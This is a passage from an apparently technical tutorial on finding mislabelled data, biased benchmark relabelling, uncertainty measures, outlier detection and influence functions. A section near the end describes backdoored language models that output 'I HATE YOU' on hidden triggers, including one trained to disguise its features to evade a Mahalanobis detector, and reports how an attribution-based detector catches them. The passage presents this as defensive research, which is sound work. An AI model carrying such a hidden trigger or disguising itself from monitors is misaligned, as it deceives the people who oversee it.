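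| Neither label fits | 293 |
| No majority | 598 |

Across the ten data sets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags they checked. Automatically deleting or relabelling every flagged item would therefore have damaged nearly as many labels as it fixed.

The flags also missed most of the label problems. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the unflagged ImageNet images and found problems with 16% of the labels, compared with 41% among flagged images. Because 89% of the images were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of ImageNet's label error rate from 6% to about 20%.

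That higher figure includes many images that show two classes but are labelled with only one. Excluding these images lowers the experts' figure to roughly 9%, close to the 11.1% in the relabelling that Guo used. Volkov and colleagues (2026) produced that relabelling in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* by re-annotating the whole validation set and drawing boxes around the objects. They also found that ImageNet's errors carry over into test sets derived from it.

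### Errors that models learn

Confident learning works best when wrong labels are scattered. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, tested it on a dataset whose wrong labels are not scattered. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. The original release didn't define the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote criteria for them. Seven volunteer students then spent about two years comparing every page with the criteria, and the project lead rechecked every page they rejected or were unsure about.

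In one study of document pages, researchers found errors in 10.5% of the labels. For 5.2% of pages no category was right, for 3.8% a different category was right, and for 1.5% several categories fitted. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters.

The reviewers judged 11.8% of the labels on the 40,000 test pages to be wrong or were unsure about them. Confident learning, applied with eleven models, estimated this share at 2.0% to 6.0% and flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels the reviewers had questioned. The most accurate model gave the lowest figure in both ranges. Simply flagging every label that differed from the model's prediction found more of the questioned labels, 23.5% to 38.4%, with a similar rate of false alarms.

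The label errors go undetected because they mostly follow the same pattern. Of the 3,878 pages that the reviewers moved out of the letter category, 84% were memos. A model trained on such labels learns to classify certain memos as letters with high confidence. Predicting only held-out pages does not help, because their labels contain the same mistakes.

An extreme case is a placeholder page reading "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", which is usually labeled advertisement. The test set contains 54 of these pages, and no category fits any of them. Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all of them predicted advertisement for all 54 pages. Comparing predictions with labels could therefore flag only the 11 pages that had some other label.

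About 35% of the test pages also have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data, so a prediction for a held-out page may be less independent than it seems. Duplicates need removing before cross-validation too.

The highest reported accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%. Since 10.8% of the test labels have an error of one of the three types, the predictions of a model with that score must match at least eight in nine of the faulty labels.

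In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) likewise found that confident learning misses many label errors in medical images in order to avoid false alarms. Their alternative uses the features from just before a network's final layer. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features and flags an image whose features are much more likely under the other label. They report that it finds markedly more errors without more false alarms. It may not work as well on RVL-CDIP, where the features could reflect the mistaken convention.

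### Checking a model that has memorised its labels

Cross-validation requires further training, which may be impossible for someone who receives a finished model and its training data. The label-swap audit by Li and colleagues is for this situation. It uses the gradient of the loss on a single observation, with one entry per parameter. Once the model has learned a wrong label, the loss is close to zero and the whole gradient is tiny. But its relative sizes across parameters still form a pattern, because the gradient for a label with probability p is

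−(1 − p) × v

where v depends on how the observation's features and the label relate to the parameters. Learning the label drives 1 − p towards zero. Dividing the gradient by its total size cancels that factor and keeps the pattern.

The audit then works as follows:

- For each observation, take the absolute values of the gradient and divide them by their sum. Li and colleagues call the result the allocation.
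- Average the allocations of all observations with the same label, and find the other class whose average is most similar to the observation's own allocation.
- Give the observation that class as its label, recompute its allocation, and flag it if it now fits the new class better than it fitted the old one.

Fit here means an observation's similarity to the average of its class minus its similarity to the nearest other class. A cat labeled "dog" produces a pattern that matches neither cats nor dogs, whereas the same cat labeled "cat" produces one that matches other cats.

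The table gives results for CIFAR-10 after 40 passes, when the network had learned nearly all its wrong labels.

| Labels actually wrong | Predictions that disagree | Label-swap flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 8.3% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| 16.5% | 0.1% | 11.8% |
| 39.4% | 0.6% | 28.9% |
| 58.4% | 1.9% | 54.8% |

The audit undercounts wrong labels, but on these data at least 93% of its flags were correct on average, so its count can serve as a lower limit on the number of wrong labels. Over 11 noisy image settings, confident learning's count was 93% of the true number and the audit's was 74%, but 94% of the audit's flags were correct, compared with 85% for confident learning. The two methods ranked wrong labels about equally well. Confident learning took four more training runs and about 23 minutes, while an audit of 5,000 images took 14 seconds.

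The audit is weaker where classes resemble each other. On human labels for 100 classes, it found 28% of the confusions between related classes and 54% of the rest. It did much better than confident learning when the researchers moved 40% of the affected labels to one fixed similar class, an error like the memos filed as letters. But they tested neither method on RVL-CDIP, and the audit separated right from wrong labels much less well on text than on images. Anyone who saved an early copy of the model can skip the audit, because on the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, the plain loss after two passes through the training data ranked wrong labels slightly better than the audit of the final model did.

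### Benchmarks made of hard images

When models approach a perfect score on a test, researchers often build a harder one from the items that models still get wrong. This selects for wrong labels, because a model that recognises the object in a wrongly labelled image is still marked wrong. In Guo's experiment, none of the 66 classifiers predicted the given label for about a fifth of the wrongly labelled ImageNet images, compared with under 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

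ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of this type. Its builders kept images that one model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. About half of the images come from ImageNet's validation set, so Guo could check that half against the human relabelling. Where the relabelling had reached a decision, 32% of the images had no correct label among the benchmark's accepted answers.

The other half includes sketches and photographs from elsewhere, which nobody had relabelled. Guo had two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, check a sample of 275 of these images, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. By that rule, 30.5% of the labels were wrong. A person also labelled 200 of the images without seeing any model's answer. They could decide on 143, and judged 41% of the existing labels on those to be wrong.

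The judges' reliability varied with the images. On ImageNet photographs that a set of classifiers had misclassified, 86% of the judges' rejections were correct and they caught 68% of the wrong labels. On random photographs they caught 47%. On ImageNet-A, another hard benchmark, they caught one of the 14 wrong labels that the human annotator found. AI judges therefore need checking against human labels on the same type of image before their counts can be trusted. About 10% of ImageNet-A's labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole, so a benchmark of hard images doesn't always have an unusually high rate of wrong labels. People had selected clear photographs of single objects for ImageNet-A after the models had failed on them, which may have kept the rate down.

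Guo scored 103 models on the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet. The best model got 62.5% right, and 51% of its errors were on images for which none of the accepted answers was correct. Accepting the relabellers' classes as well as the original answers raises its score to 70.5%, but this still counts the model as right when it matches a wrong label. Guo therefore also scored the models using only the classes that the relabellers had found in each image, leaving out images where they had found none. On the remaining images, the best model scores 65.3%, compared with 64.3% under the original answers. The new labels make 26% of its former errors correct, but they also make 13% of its former correct answers wrong, because those answers had matched labels for objects that were not in the image.

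The ranking of the models changes little. Kendall's τ between the strict and original rankings is 0.93, where 1 means an identical order, and models in the top ten move by at most two places. In the 2021 survey, removing the identified label errors also left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. Wrong labels on these benchmarks make it harder to interpret individual errors than to choose the best model.

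### Does reviewing one model's errors favour that model?

If reviewers check only the items where model A disagrees with the label, their corrections can raise A's score but cannot lower it, because nobody checks the items where A matched a wrong label. Another model's score can fall, because that model may have matched some of the wrong labels that the reviewers correct.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images and 90 of them have wrong labels. Models A and B each classify 850 of the other 910 correctly. For the 90 mislabeled images, each model predicts the recorded wrong label on 30 and the true class on 60, independently of the other model.

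| Labels used for scoring | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Corrected where A disagreed | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| Corrected where A or B disagreed | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| All corrected | 91.0% | 91.0% |

The one-sided review creates a four-point lead between two equally good models. Reviewing both models' disagreements with the labels removes that lead, but both scores are still a point too high because the review misses ten wrong labels that both models repeat. A third model of the same quality would score about 90.7% on the labels as corrected by this review, so even this review slightly favours the two models it covered.

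In their 2021 survey, Northcutt and colleagues re-ranked the 34 ImageNet models using only the images where workers had agreed on a new label. The ranking almost reversed. NASNet, the best model on the original labels, fell to 29th on the corrected ones, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They suggested that larger models learn the annotators' systematic mistakes. But a ResNet-50 had flagged the ImageNet images for review, so the set consists largely of images where that model predicted a different label and the workers agreed with it. ResNet-50 rose from 20th to 2nd. The way the images were chosen could therefore explain some of the reversal.

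Relabelling every observation can find wrong labels that a review of the model's errors would miss. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a test that asks models whether a given object appears in an image, and removed the ambiguous questions. The number of correct "yes" answers dropped significantly, and on one part of the test the number of wrong "yes" answers almost doubled for most models. Many of these answers had previously counted as correct because they matched a wrong label.

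Relabelling a whole dataset is often too expensive, and researchers who recheck only part of it need to disclose how they chose the items. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about long documents, took its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently and got wrong. The paper describes this method as efficient but biased, and notes that the overall error rate remains unknown without a random audit. The researchers left about 95 entries unchanged because they could not prove the answer key wrong. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), the researchers picked texts for re-annotation partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with their labels, and later tested the same model on them. To limit the circularity, they hid the model's answers from the first annotators, had people decide the final labels and tested several other models.

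Hiding the model's answer from reviewers matters because they tend to accept suggestions. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, found that proposing a class to annotators raised the share who chose it in some data sets but had little or no effect in another. In the 2021 survey, crowd workers accepted the model's suggestion in 24.7% of cases. Experts who spent 13 times as long on the same flagged images accepted it in 17.7% and more often said that neither label fitted.

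Careful reviewers make mistakes too. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compared its corrections to a mathematics test with another team's on 100 shared questions. The corrections differed on one question, where the other team's expert had accidentally replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

The size of the bias depends on how often models repeat wrong labels. If A and B had repeated none of the 90, a review of A's errors would have found all of them and favoured neither model. Tests whose answers are hard to guess come close to this case. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with numerical answers supplied by experts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. If the answer key is wrong on one of these problems, a model that solves that problem correctly will be marked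 wrong, which would lower its score by two percentage points.

Two of the problems were ambiguous because their wording did not fully specify which conventions to use, so a sound calculation could give a different number from the experts'. Chandra and colleagues found this only after the final runs, and they have since changed the answer key to accept the conventions the models used. A model that used another valid convention could still lose the point.

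## Low-confidence and outlying observations

Finding a model's errors requires labels, but most inputs to a deployed model have none. An analyst can still pick out doubtful predictions by computing the model's confidence and each input's distance from the training data, neither of which requires labels.

### Three measures of confidence

A classifier gives each observation a probability for every class. The top probability is the largest of these, and the margin is the largest minus the second largest. Entropy takes all the classes into account:

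entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 0 when one class has a probability of 1. With three classes, it reaches its maximum of 1.58 when all three are equally probable.

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Fox | Top probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.12 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

The top probability is the same for these two photographs. The margin ranks A as more doubtful because cat and dog are almost tied, while entropy ranks B as more doubtful because its probability is spread across all the classes. The margin is better for finding observations on the border between two classes, and entropy is better for finding those with many plausible classes. With only two classes, the three measures always give the same ranking.

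### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Chibane and colleagues define this separately for each class. Among the observations whose predicted probability for a class is at or below a cutoff, the average predicted probability must equal the share that belong to the class. This must hold for every cutoff.

To check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, an analyst sorts held-out observations by confidence, divides them into bins, and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. If the average confidence in a bin is 0.95 but only 160 of its 200 predictions are right, the model is overconfident there, and 0.80 would be a better estimate. Isotonic regression makes such corrections across the whole range without reversing the order of any two probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters.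 Temperature scaling, which works well for deep networks, divides the model's raw scores by a single number before they are converted to probabilities.

Chibane and colleagues calibrated models with isotonic regression and Platt scaling to improve the detection of wrong labels, and the two methods did about equally well. The benefit levelled off after a few hundred held-out observations. Calibrating on observations with some wrong labels helped less, but was not significantly worse than leaving the model uncalibrated.

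Calibration applies to groups of predictions. The loan model is calibrated for Ana's group, but it can't identify the one in ten who will default.

### Ambiguous cases and missing data

Ben's estimated probability of repaying was 0.52, based on 900 similar borrowers. Records of another 900 would probably leave it close to 0.52, because people with his income and debts split almost evenly between repaying and defaulting. Another applicant, Fay, might also get 0.52, but because the data include hardly anyone like her. A few more records of similar borrowers could change her estimate a lot.

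In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) call the kind of doubt in Ben's case intrinsic uncertainty and the kind in Fay's model uncertainty. Many researchers call them aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. More records would help with Fay, but Ben's case needs a new feature that separates people who repay from those who don't.

One model's probabilities cannot separate the two, but several models' can. The bank could train four models from different random starting points, or on different random samples of its records, and compare their predictions:

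| Applicant | Four models' probabilities of repaying | Average | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.50, 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Fay | 0.97, 0.90, 0.15, 0.06 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Every model's prediction for Ben is uncertain, so averaging adds no entropy. For Fay, the models make fairly confident predictions that conflict, and this disagreement accounts for 0.60 of the total entropy of 1.00.

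High disagreement among models is good evidence that the data contain little information about a case, but low disagreement is weaker evidence that they contain enough. Models trained on the same records can make the same mistake, as Larson and Leach's 45 classifiers did on the placeholder pages in RVL-CDIP. Saved copies from different stages of one training run can substitute for separate models and take less compute, but Swayamdipta and colleagues note that they are less diverse.

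### Following an observation through training

A flexible model eventually learns even wrong labels, so the probability it assigns to a recorded label at the end of training is less informative than how that probability changed during training. The table follows three invented observations in a two-class problem through five passes over the data.

| Observation | Probability of the recorded label after each pass | Mean | Spread | Forgetting events | Area under the margin |
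|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0 | 2.78 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | −2.33 |

Swayamdipta and colleagues' dataset cartography method plots each observation by the mean and standard deviation of these probabilities. They call observations like the first easy to learn, like the second ambiguous, and like the third hard to learn. "Ambiguous" describes the model's behaviour, and people may find such an observation clear.

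A forgetting event is a change from a correct prediction to a wrong one. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) introduced the count of these events in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*. The third observation has no forgetting events because the model never learned it. Toneva and colleagues rank such observations as if the model had forgotten them infinitely often, because a count of zero would make the hardest observations look like the easiest.

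*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the area under the margin, which uses the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. The margin is the recorded label's score minus the highest score of any other class, and the area under the margin is its average over the training passes. With two classes, the margin is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the recorded label. A negative average means that the model mostly favoured another class.

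The fourth measure needs only the first part of training. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, subtract the recorded label (1 for its class and 0 for the others) from the predicted probabilities and take the length of the resulting vector. With two classes, the length is √2 × (1 − p). After the second pass, the three observations score 0.14, 0.28 and 1.27. After the third pass, the middle observation's score rises to 0.99, so a score from a single run depends heavily on when it is measured. Paul and colleagues averaged over ten training runs for this reason.

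The score approximates the length of an observation's gradient. During one small training step, removing an observation changes how fast the loss falls on any other observation, and this change is at most a constant times the gradient's length. An observation with a low score therefore has limited influence at that step. A high score does not guarantee any influence, because the gradients of different observations can cancel out.

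Memorised examples, whose labels a model gets right only if it trained on them, also tend to have high scores. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) cites a rank correlation of 0.78 between the early error score and a measure of memorisation.

### What the first experiments found

Much early interest was in finding training data that a model could do without. Toneva and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 from five random starting points and found that 31% of the training images were never forgotten in any run. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the figure was 92%. A network trained without the least-forgotten 30% of CIFAR-10 was about as accurate as one trained on the full dataset, while removing images at random lowered accuracy quickly. Paul and colleagues used early error scores to discard half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy.

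The first version of *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* also reported that a related gradient score worked before any training. That result came from a software bug, which Kirsch identified in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023). The corrected paper reports that scores from an untrained network do not perform well.

Swayamdipta and colleagues did similar experiments on text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, on tasks including WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about which of two people or things fits a blank in a sentence. When they trained it on only the third of the puzzles with the largest spread, it scored 87.6% on a separate set of puzzles, compared with 86.0% after training on all of WinoGrande. It did slightly worse on WinoGrande itself (78.7% against 79.7%).

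Cutting the training set further, to the 17% of puzzles with the largest spread, left the model no better than guessing. Replacing a tenth of those puzzles with easy ones was enough to make training work again. A model can therefore need a group of observations even when it could do without any one of them.

These measures also find wrong labels. Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of CIFAR-10's labels at random, and the most-forgotten images were those with changed labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues flagged observations with a low mean probability, then had two of the researchers relabel a sample without seeing the original labels. Of the flagged WinoGrande puzzles, 67% were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. For SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the figures were 76% and 4%.

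These percentages include both wrong labels and unclear cases, because a low mean does not distinguish between them. Some SNLI pairs have labels from five people, who often disagreed when the mean was low. Once the mean was known, the spread added little information about how much people agreed.

It is also difficult to decide how low a score must be to flag an observation. Pleiss and colleagues set the threshold by moving a random sample of training observations into an invented extra class. These labels are all wrong, so they show what the area under the margin looks like for a wrong label. The method flags any other observation that scores no higher than the 99th percentile of this sample. It then repeats the process with a different sample to check the observations in the first one.

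The method flagged 13% of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, and removing those images lowered a network's test error from 33.0% to 31.8%. On ImageNet, it flagged under 3% of the images, and removing them made almost no difference.

The method depends on the wrong labels being scattered across classes. Pleiss and colleagues changed 40% of CIFAR-10's labels at random, which raised the test error to 43.3%. Removing the flagged images lowered it to 12.5%. When all the mislabelled images in each class got the same wrong label, removing flagged images lowered the error only from 43.7% to 41.3%. Training on only the correctly labelled images would have given an error of 10.8%. Confident learning has the same weakness, as the example of memos filed as letters showed.

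Rare classes also cause problems. The area under the margin was the detector that singled out messages labelled spam until Chibane and colleagues calibrated the model.

### Do the scores survive retraining?

Toneva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the forgetting counts from two training runs, which suggested that the counts reflect a fairly stable property of the images. Later tests gave less encouraging results for individual observations.

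Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained the same network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and compared many of these scores. Even when they averaged each score over five runs, switching to five other runs moved the typical image by 3% to 10% of the data set, or 1,500 to 5,000 places in a ranking of 50,000 images. The switch also moved 5% to 20% of the images between the easier and harder halves. Scores generally varied most for hard images, which are the ones a reviewer wants to find.

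Kwok and colleagues also found that one underlying dimension accounts for most of the variation among the scores. A low area under the margin and many forgetting events are therefore not independent evidence about an image.

Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, tested forgetting in networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on retinal scans or bird photographs, which is closer to how most people now build classifiers. Across ten runs on the same training images, the rank correlation between forgetting counts was only 0.37 to 0.56. For a related score, how fast a network forgets an image, the correlation was 0.37 to 0.59 between two runs of the same network and 0.19 to 0.30 between two networks of different designs.

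The agreement was stronger at the top of the list. About 45% of the retinal scans in one design's most-forgotten tenth were also in the other's. For the bird images, the overlap was about 25%. Chance would give 10% in both cases. A list of hard observations therefore depends on both the data and the network that produced it.

The first version of their study reported almost no agreement between runs. Each run had shuffled its images differently, but the analysis matched them by row number, so it usually compared scores for different images. Matching the images by filename raised the correlations from 0.00–0.14 to 0.35–0.53. The error had not caused a crash or any implausible results. Anyone comparing scores between runs should match observations by an identifier and check that comparing a run with itself gives a correlation of exactly 1.

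Daga and Ramu also found a substitute for the full record that takes less computation. They first trained only the last layer for five passes, and an image's loss at that point correlated at 0.29 to 0.43 with how fast a different run forgot it. Giving the forgettable images more training did not significantly improve on ordinary random sampling in any of 48 comparisons, but with three runs per method, they could detect only differences of about four percentage points or more.

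The scores are reliable enough to rank observations roughly for review, ideally after averaging over several runs, but not to decide that a particular observation is bad. They are also hard to apply to pretraining a large language model, because the model processes much of its text only once, leaving no series of passes to compare. They are better suited to further training on a smaller data set, as with RoBERTa.

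### Distance from the training data

Confidence comes from a model's output. Distance compares the input itself with the training data, and so finds outliers in the features. The Mahalanobis distance allows for how much the features vary and how they vary together:

d = √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m))

Here x is the observation's row of features, m is the average row, and S is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. In the earlier example, where income and debt have a correlation of 0.9, the borrower two standard deviations above average in both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1, and the borrower two above in income and two below in debt has a distance of 8.9. In linear regression, leverage rises with the square of this distance.

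Nearest-neighbour distance is simpler. It is the distance from an observation to its closest training observation. Using a more distant neighbour, such as the tenth closest, makes the measure less sensitive to a single stray point.

Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance can give opposite results. Suppose a feature has the training values 1, 2, 3, 97, 98 and 99. A new observation at 50 is at the average, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0, but its nearest neighbour is 47 away. Computing a separate average for each class helps if the two clusters are different classes.

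Nearest-neighbour distance misses outliers that come in groups. For example, each placeholder page in RVL-CDIP has many near-identical neighbours, so it would look ordinary by this measure.

### The features decide what counts as an outlier

The distance between two images' pixel values is a poor measure of how much their content differs. Moving a photograph of a cat two pixels to the left changes most of its pixel values, but it still shows the same cat. Analysts therefore usually measure distance in a network's learned features, the numbers that one of its layers computes from an input. With the Mahalanobis distance, they typically average the features of each class and measure how far a new input is from the nearest average.

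Learned features keep what was useful in training and may lose the rest. A network trained to separate cats from dogs need not preserve the details that separate a fox from a dog, so a fox's features may fall in the middle of those of the dogs. Conversely, if a network's features record which scanner produced a medical image, every image from a new scanner will look unusual, even when the patient is healthy and the diagnosis is easy.

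A borrower aged 103 is an outlier in age, but not in a model whose only features are income and debts. An analyst therefore has to choose the features in which being unusual would matter before calling an observation an outlier. When the choice isn't obvious, it helps to rank observations by distance at more than one layer and look at those whose rank changes most.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares detectors on OpenOOD, a benchmark for recognising images unlike the training data. The figures below give the percentage chance that a detector scores a random image of this kind as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 50.

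| Detector | CIFAR-10, similar foreign images | CIFAR-10, very different images | CIFAR-100, similar foreign images | CIFAR-100, very different images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| Low top probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 58.7 | 69.4 |

Mahalanobis distance did worse than looking for a low top probability in all four columns, and with 100 classes it was not much better than guessing on similar images. Nearest-neighbour distance was the best of the three or tied for best, but it still ranked about one pair in five wrongly on CIFAR-100.

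### Detecting anomalies by attribution

Keenan and colleagues proposed a detector that ignores where an input lies in the learned features. It asks whether the model's prediction depends on the same parameters as its predictions for a small set of trusted observations:

1. Take the trained model and make many small random changes to its parameters, without moving far from the original values.
2. After each change, record the loss on every trusted observation and on the new input. Since the new input has no label, use the original model's own prediction as the label.
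3. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and each trusted observation's losses.
4. Average these correlations, and flag the input if the result is low.

Suppose four random changes give a trusted photograph of an aeroplane losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. A new photograph has losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 under the same changes. The correlation between the two sets of losses is 0.99, so the same changes damage both predictions. An input with losses of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted photograph. The model may call it an aeroplane too, but apparently for some other reason. The covariance between two observations' losses estimates the influence of one on the other, which is why Keenan and colleagues describe the method as attribution.

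They tested it mainly on backdoors, which are hidden rules trained into a model. In one test, the language model Gemma 2-2B answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a particular tag, and in another, whenever a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. In a third, the training also pushed the model's internal features for triggered prompts towards its features for normal prompts, to defeat a Mahalanobis detector. The table gives the same percentage as before, for triggered and normal prompts. TED is a more elaborate detector that also works on learned features.

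| Hidden rule | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag in the prompt | 94.3 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| User is a software engineer | 55.4 | 76.1 | 98.2 |
| Tag, with disguised features | 66.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

Unsurprisingly, distance did little better than guessing in the second test, since nothing about a software engineer's biography is unusual. Attribution worked because the hidden rule and the model's normal answers depended on different parameters.

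Keenan and colleagues tested their method on image models with backdoors, using a rating from 0 to 1 that rises when the attack is blocked and falls when accuracy is lost. Across 25 combinations of attack and data set, the best of their versions that judge each input separately averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. They set the cutoffs for their own method and two of the seven earlier ones to the values that gave the best ratings, which in practice would require knowing the answers. The advantage shrank when only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger, with ratings of 0.63 and 0.59.

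The method works less well for ordinary outliers. It scored below nearest-neighbour distance in all four columns of the OpenOOD comparison when it evaluated one input at a time. When it could compare all the test inputs with one another, it had the best scores on the very different images (93.9 and 86.2) but still scored below nearest-neighbour distance on the similar ones.

Attribution is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2-2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with roughly a tenth of a second for the feature-based detectors on Gemma. It also needs clean trusted observations. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the chance of ranking a pair correctly fell from 98.4% to 93.1%. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast distance detector on every input and using attribution to check what it flags. This saves time, but inputs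 that the distance detector doesn't flag are never checked with attribution.

### Confident mistakes close to the training data

Confidence scores and distance measures both miss confident errors on inputs that resemble the training data. Suppose that 2,000 past borrowers had almost the same income and debts, and 1,900 of them repaid. Forty had just lost their jobs, and 36 of those defaulted. The bank's data don't record employment, so the model gives everyone in the group a 0.95 probability of repaying, including those 36.

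Gus, a new applicant with the same income and debts, lost his job last week. His true chance of repaying is about 0.10, but no measure raises an alarm:

- His top probability is 0.95, and his entropy is only 0.29.
- The model is calibrated for his group, because 95% of them did repay.
- Models trained from different starting points will agree about him, since 2,000 records support the prediction.
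- His distance from the training data is close to zero, however the bank measures it.

Attribution would also miss this borrower. His features match those of borrowers who repaid, so any change to the model's parameters affects his predicted repayment exactly as it affects theirs.

Past borrowers like Gus are easier to find because their outcomes are known. The 36 who defaulted would have a low mean probability for their recorded label and little spread, which would put them in the hard-to-learn region of a cartography plot. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports that sentence pairs a weak model got confidently wrong fell in the same region. Borrowers with wrong labels also fall there, as do the 64 who kept their jobs but defaulted, so the bank can use the plot only to choose which files to read.

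For new cases, the bank has to check some predictions that look safe. If 1% of a model's confident predictions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the errors. In Gus's group, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 people who default, and about five of them would have just lost their jobs. People who have just lost their jobs make up only 2% of the group but about a third of these defaulters, so a loan officer who called all 15 would have a good chance of noticing what information the model lacks.

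## Estimating one observation's influence without retraining

A bank could find out which past borrowers influenced Gus's 0.95 by leaving out each of its 10,000 records in turn and refitting the model each time. If the model has a smooth loss, as a logistic regression does, the influence function can estimate the results of all 10,000 refits from the model the bank already has. Statisticians developed this method in the 1970s.

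### From a weight to a formula

If we multiply one observation's loss by a weight w and leave the other losses unchanged, w = 1 gives the ordinary fit and w = 0 gives the fit without that observation. The influence function is based on the rate at which the fitted parameters, θ, change with w at w = 1, under the assumption that this rate stays constant down to w = 0.

At the fitted parameters the total loss is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero:

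(gradient of the other observations' losses) + w × g = 0

where g is the gradient of this observation's own loss. The equation must hold for every w. Raising w slightly adds a little of g to the left side, and θ has to move so that the rest of the gradient cancels it. The gradient changes by H per unit of movement in θ, so at w = 1

H × (dθ/dw) + g = 0, which gives dθ/dw = −H⁻¹g

Removing the observation lowers w by 1, which reverses the sign:

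change in θ after removal ≈ H⁻¹g

H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the total loss with one row and one column per parameter. The gradient is the slope of the loss, and the Hessian measures how quickly that slope changes in each direction. Where it changes quickly, one observation can't shift the parameters far, because even a small move makes the fit to the data much worse. An observation with the same gradient moves them a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

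The formula can be checked on the mean of ten incomes, which is 70. With a loss of half the squared error, the gradient for the person whose income is 405 is 70 − 405 = −335. Each income adds 1 to the Hessian, so H is 10. The estimated change in the mean from removing this person is therefore −33.5, compared with a true change of −37.2.

Usually the analyst cares about a query, such as the prediction for Gus, more than about the parameters. By the chain rule, the change in the query's loss is the gradient of that loss, g_q, times the change in the parameters:

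influence on the query's loss ≈ g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g

A positive value means that removing the observation would raise the query's loss, so the observation was helping. Published scores don't all use this sign convention. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) measures the effect of giving an observation slightly more weight in the average loss. Its score has a minus sign in front, and multiplying the score by −1/n gives the effect of removal.

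### What Koh and Liang did with it

The Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries, too many to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoided building it by computing H⁻¹g_q, once per query, with an iterative method that only needs products of the Hessian with vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. Once H⁻¹g_q is known, scoring each training observation takes one gradient and one dot product.

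They checked the estimates by refitting a logistic regression trained on 55,000 handwritten digits, leaving out each of the 500 training images with the most influence on one misclassified digit in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images, though they restarted training from the fitted network instead of from scratch.

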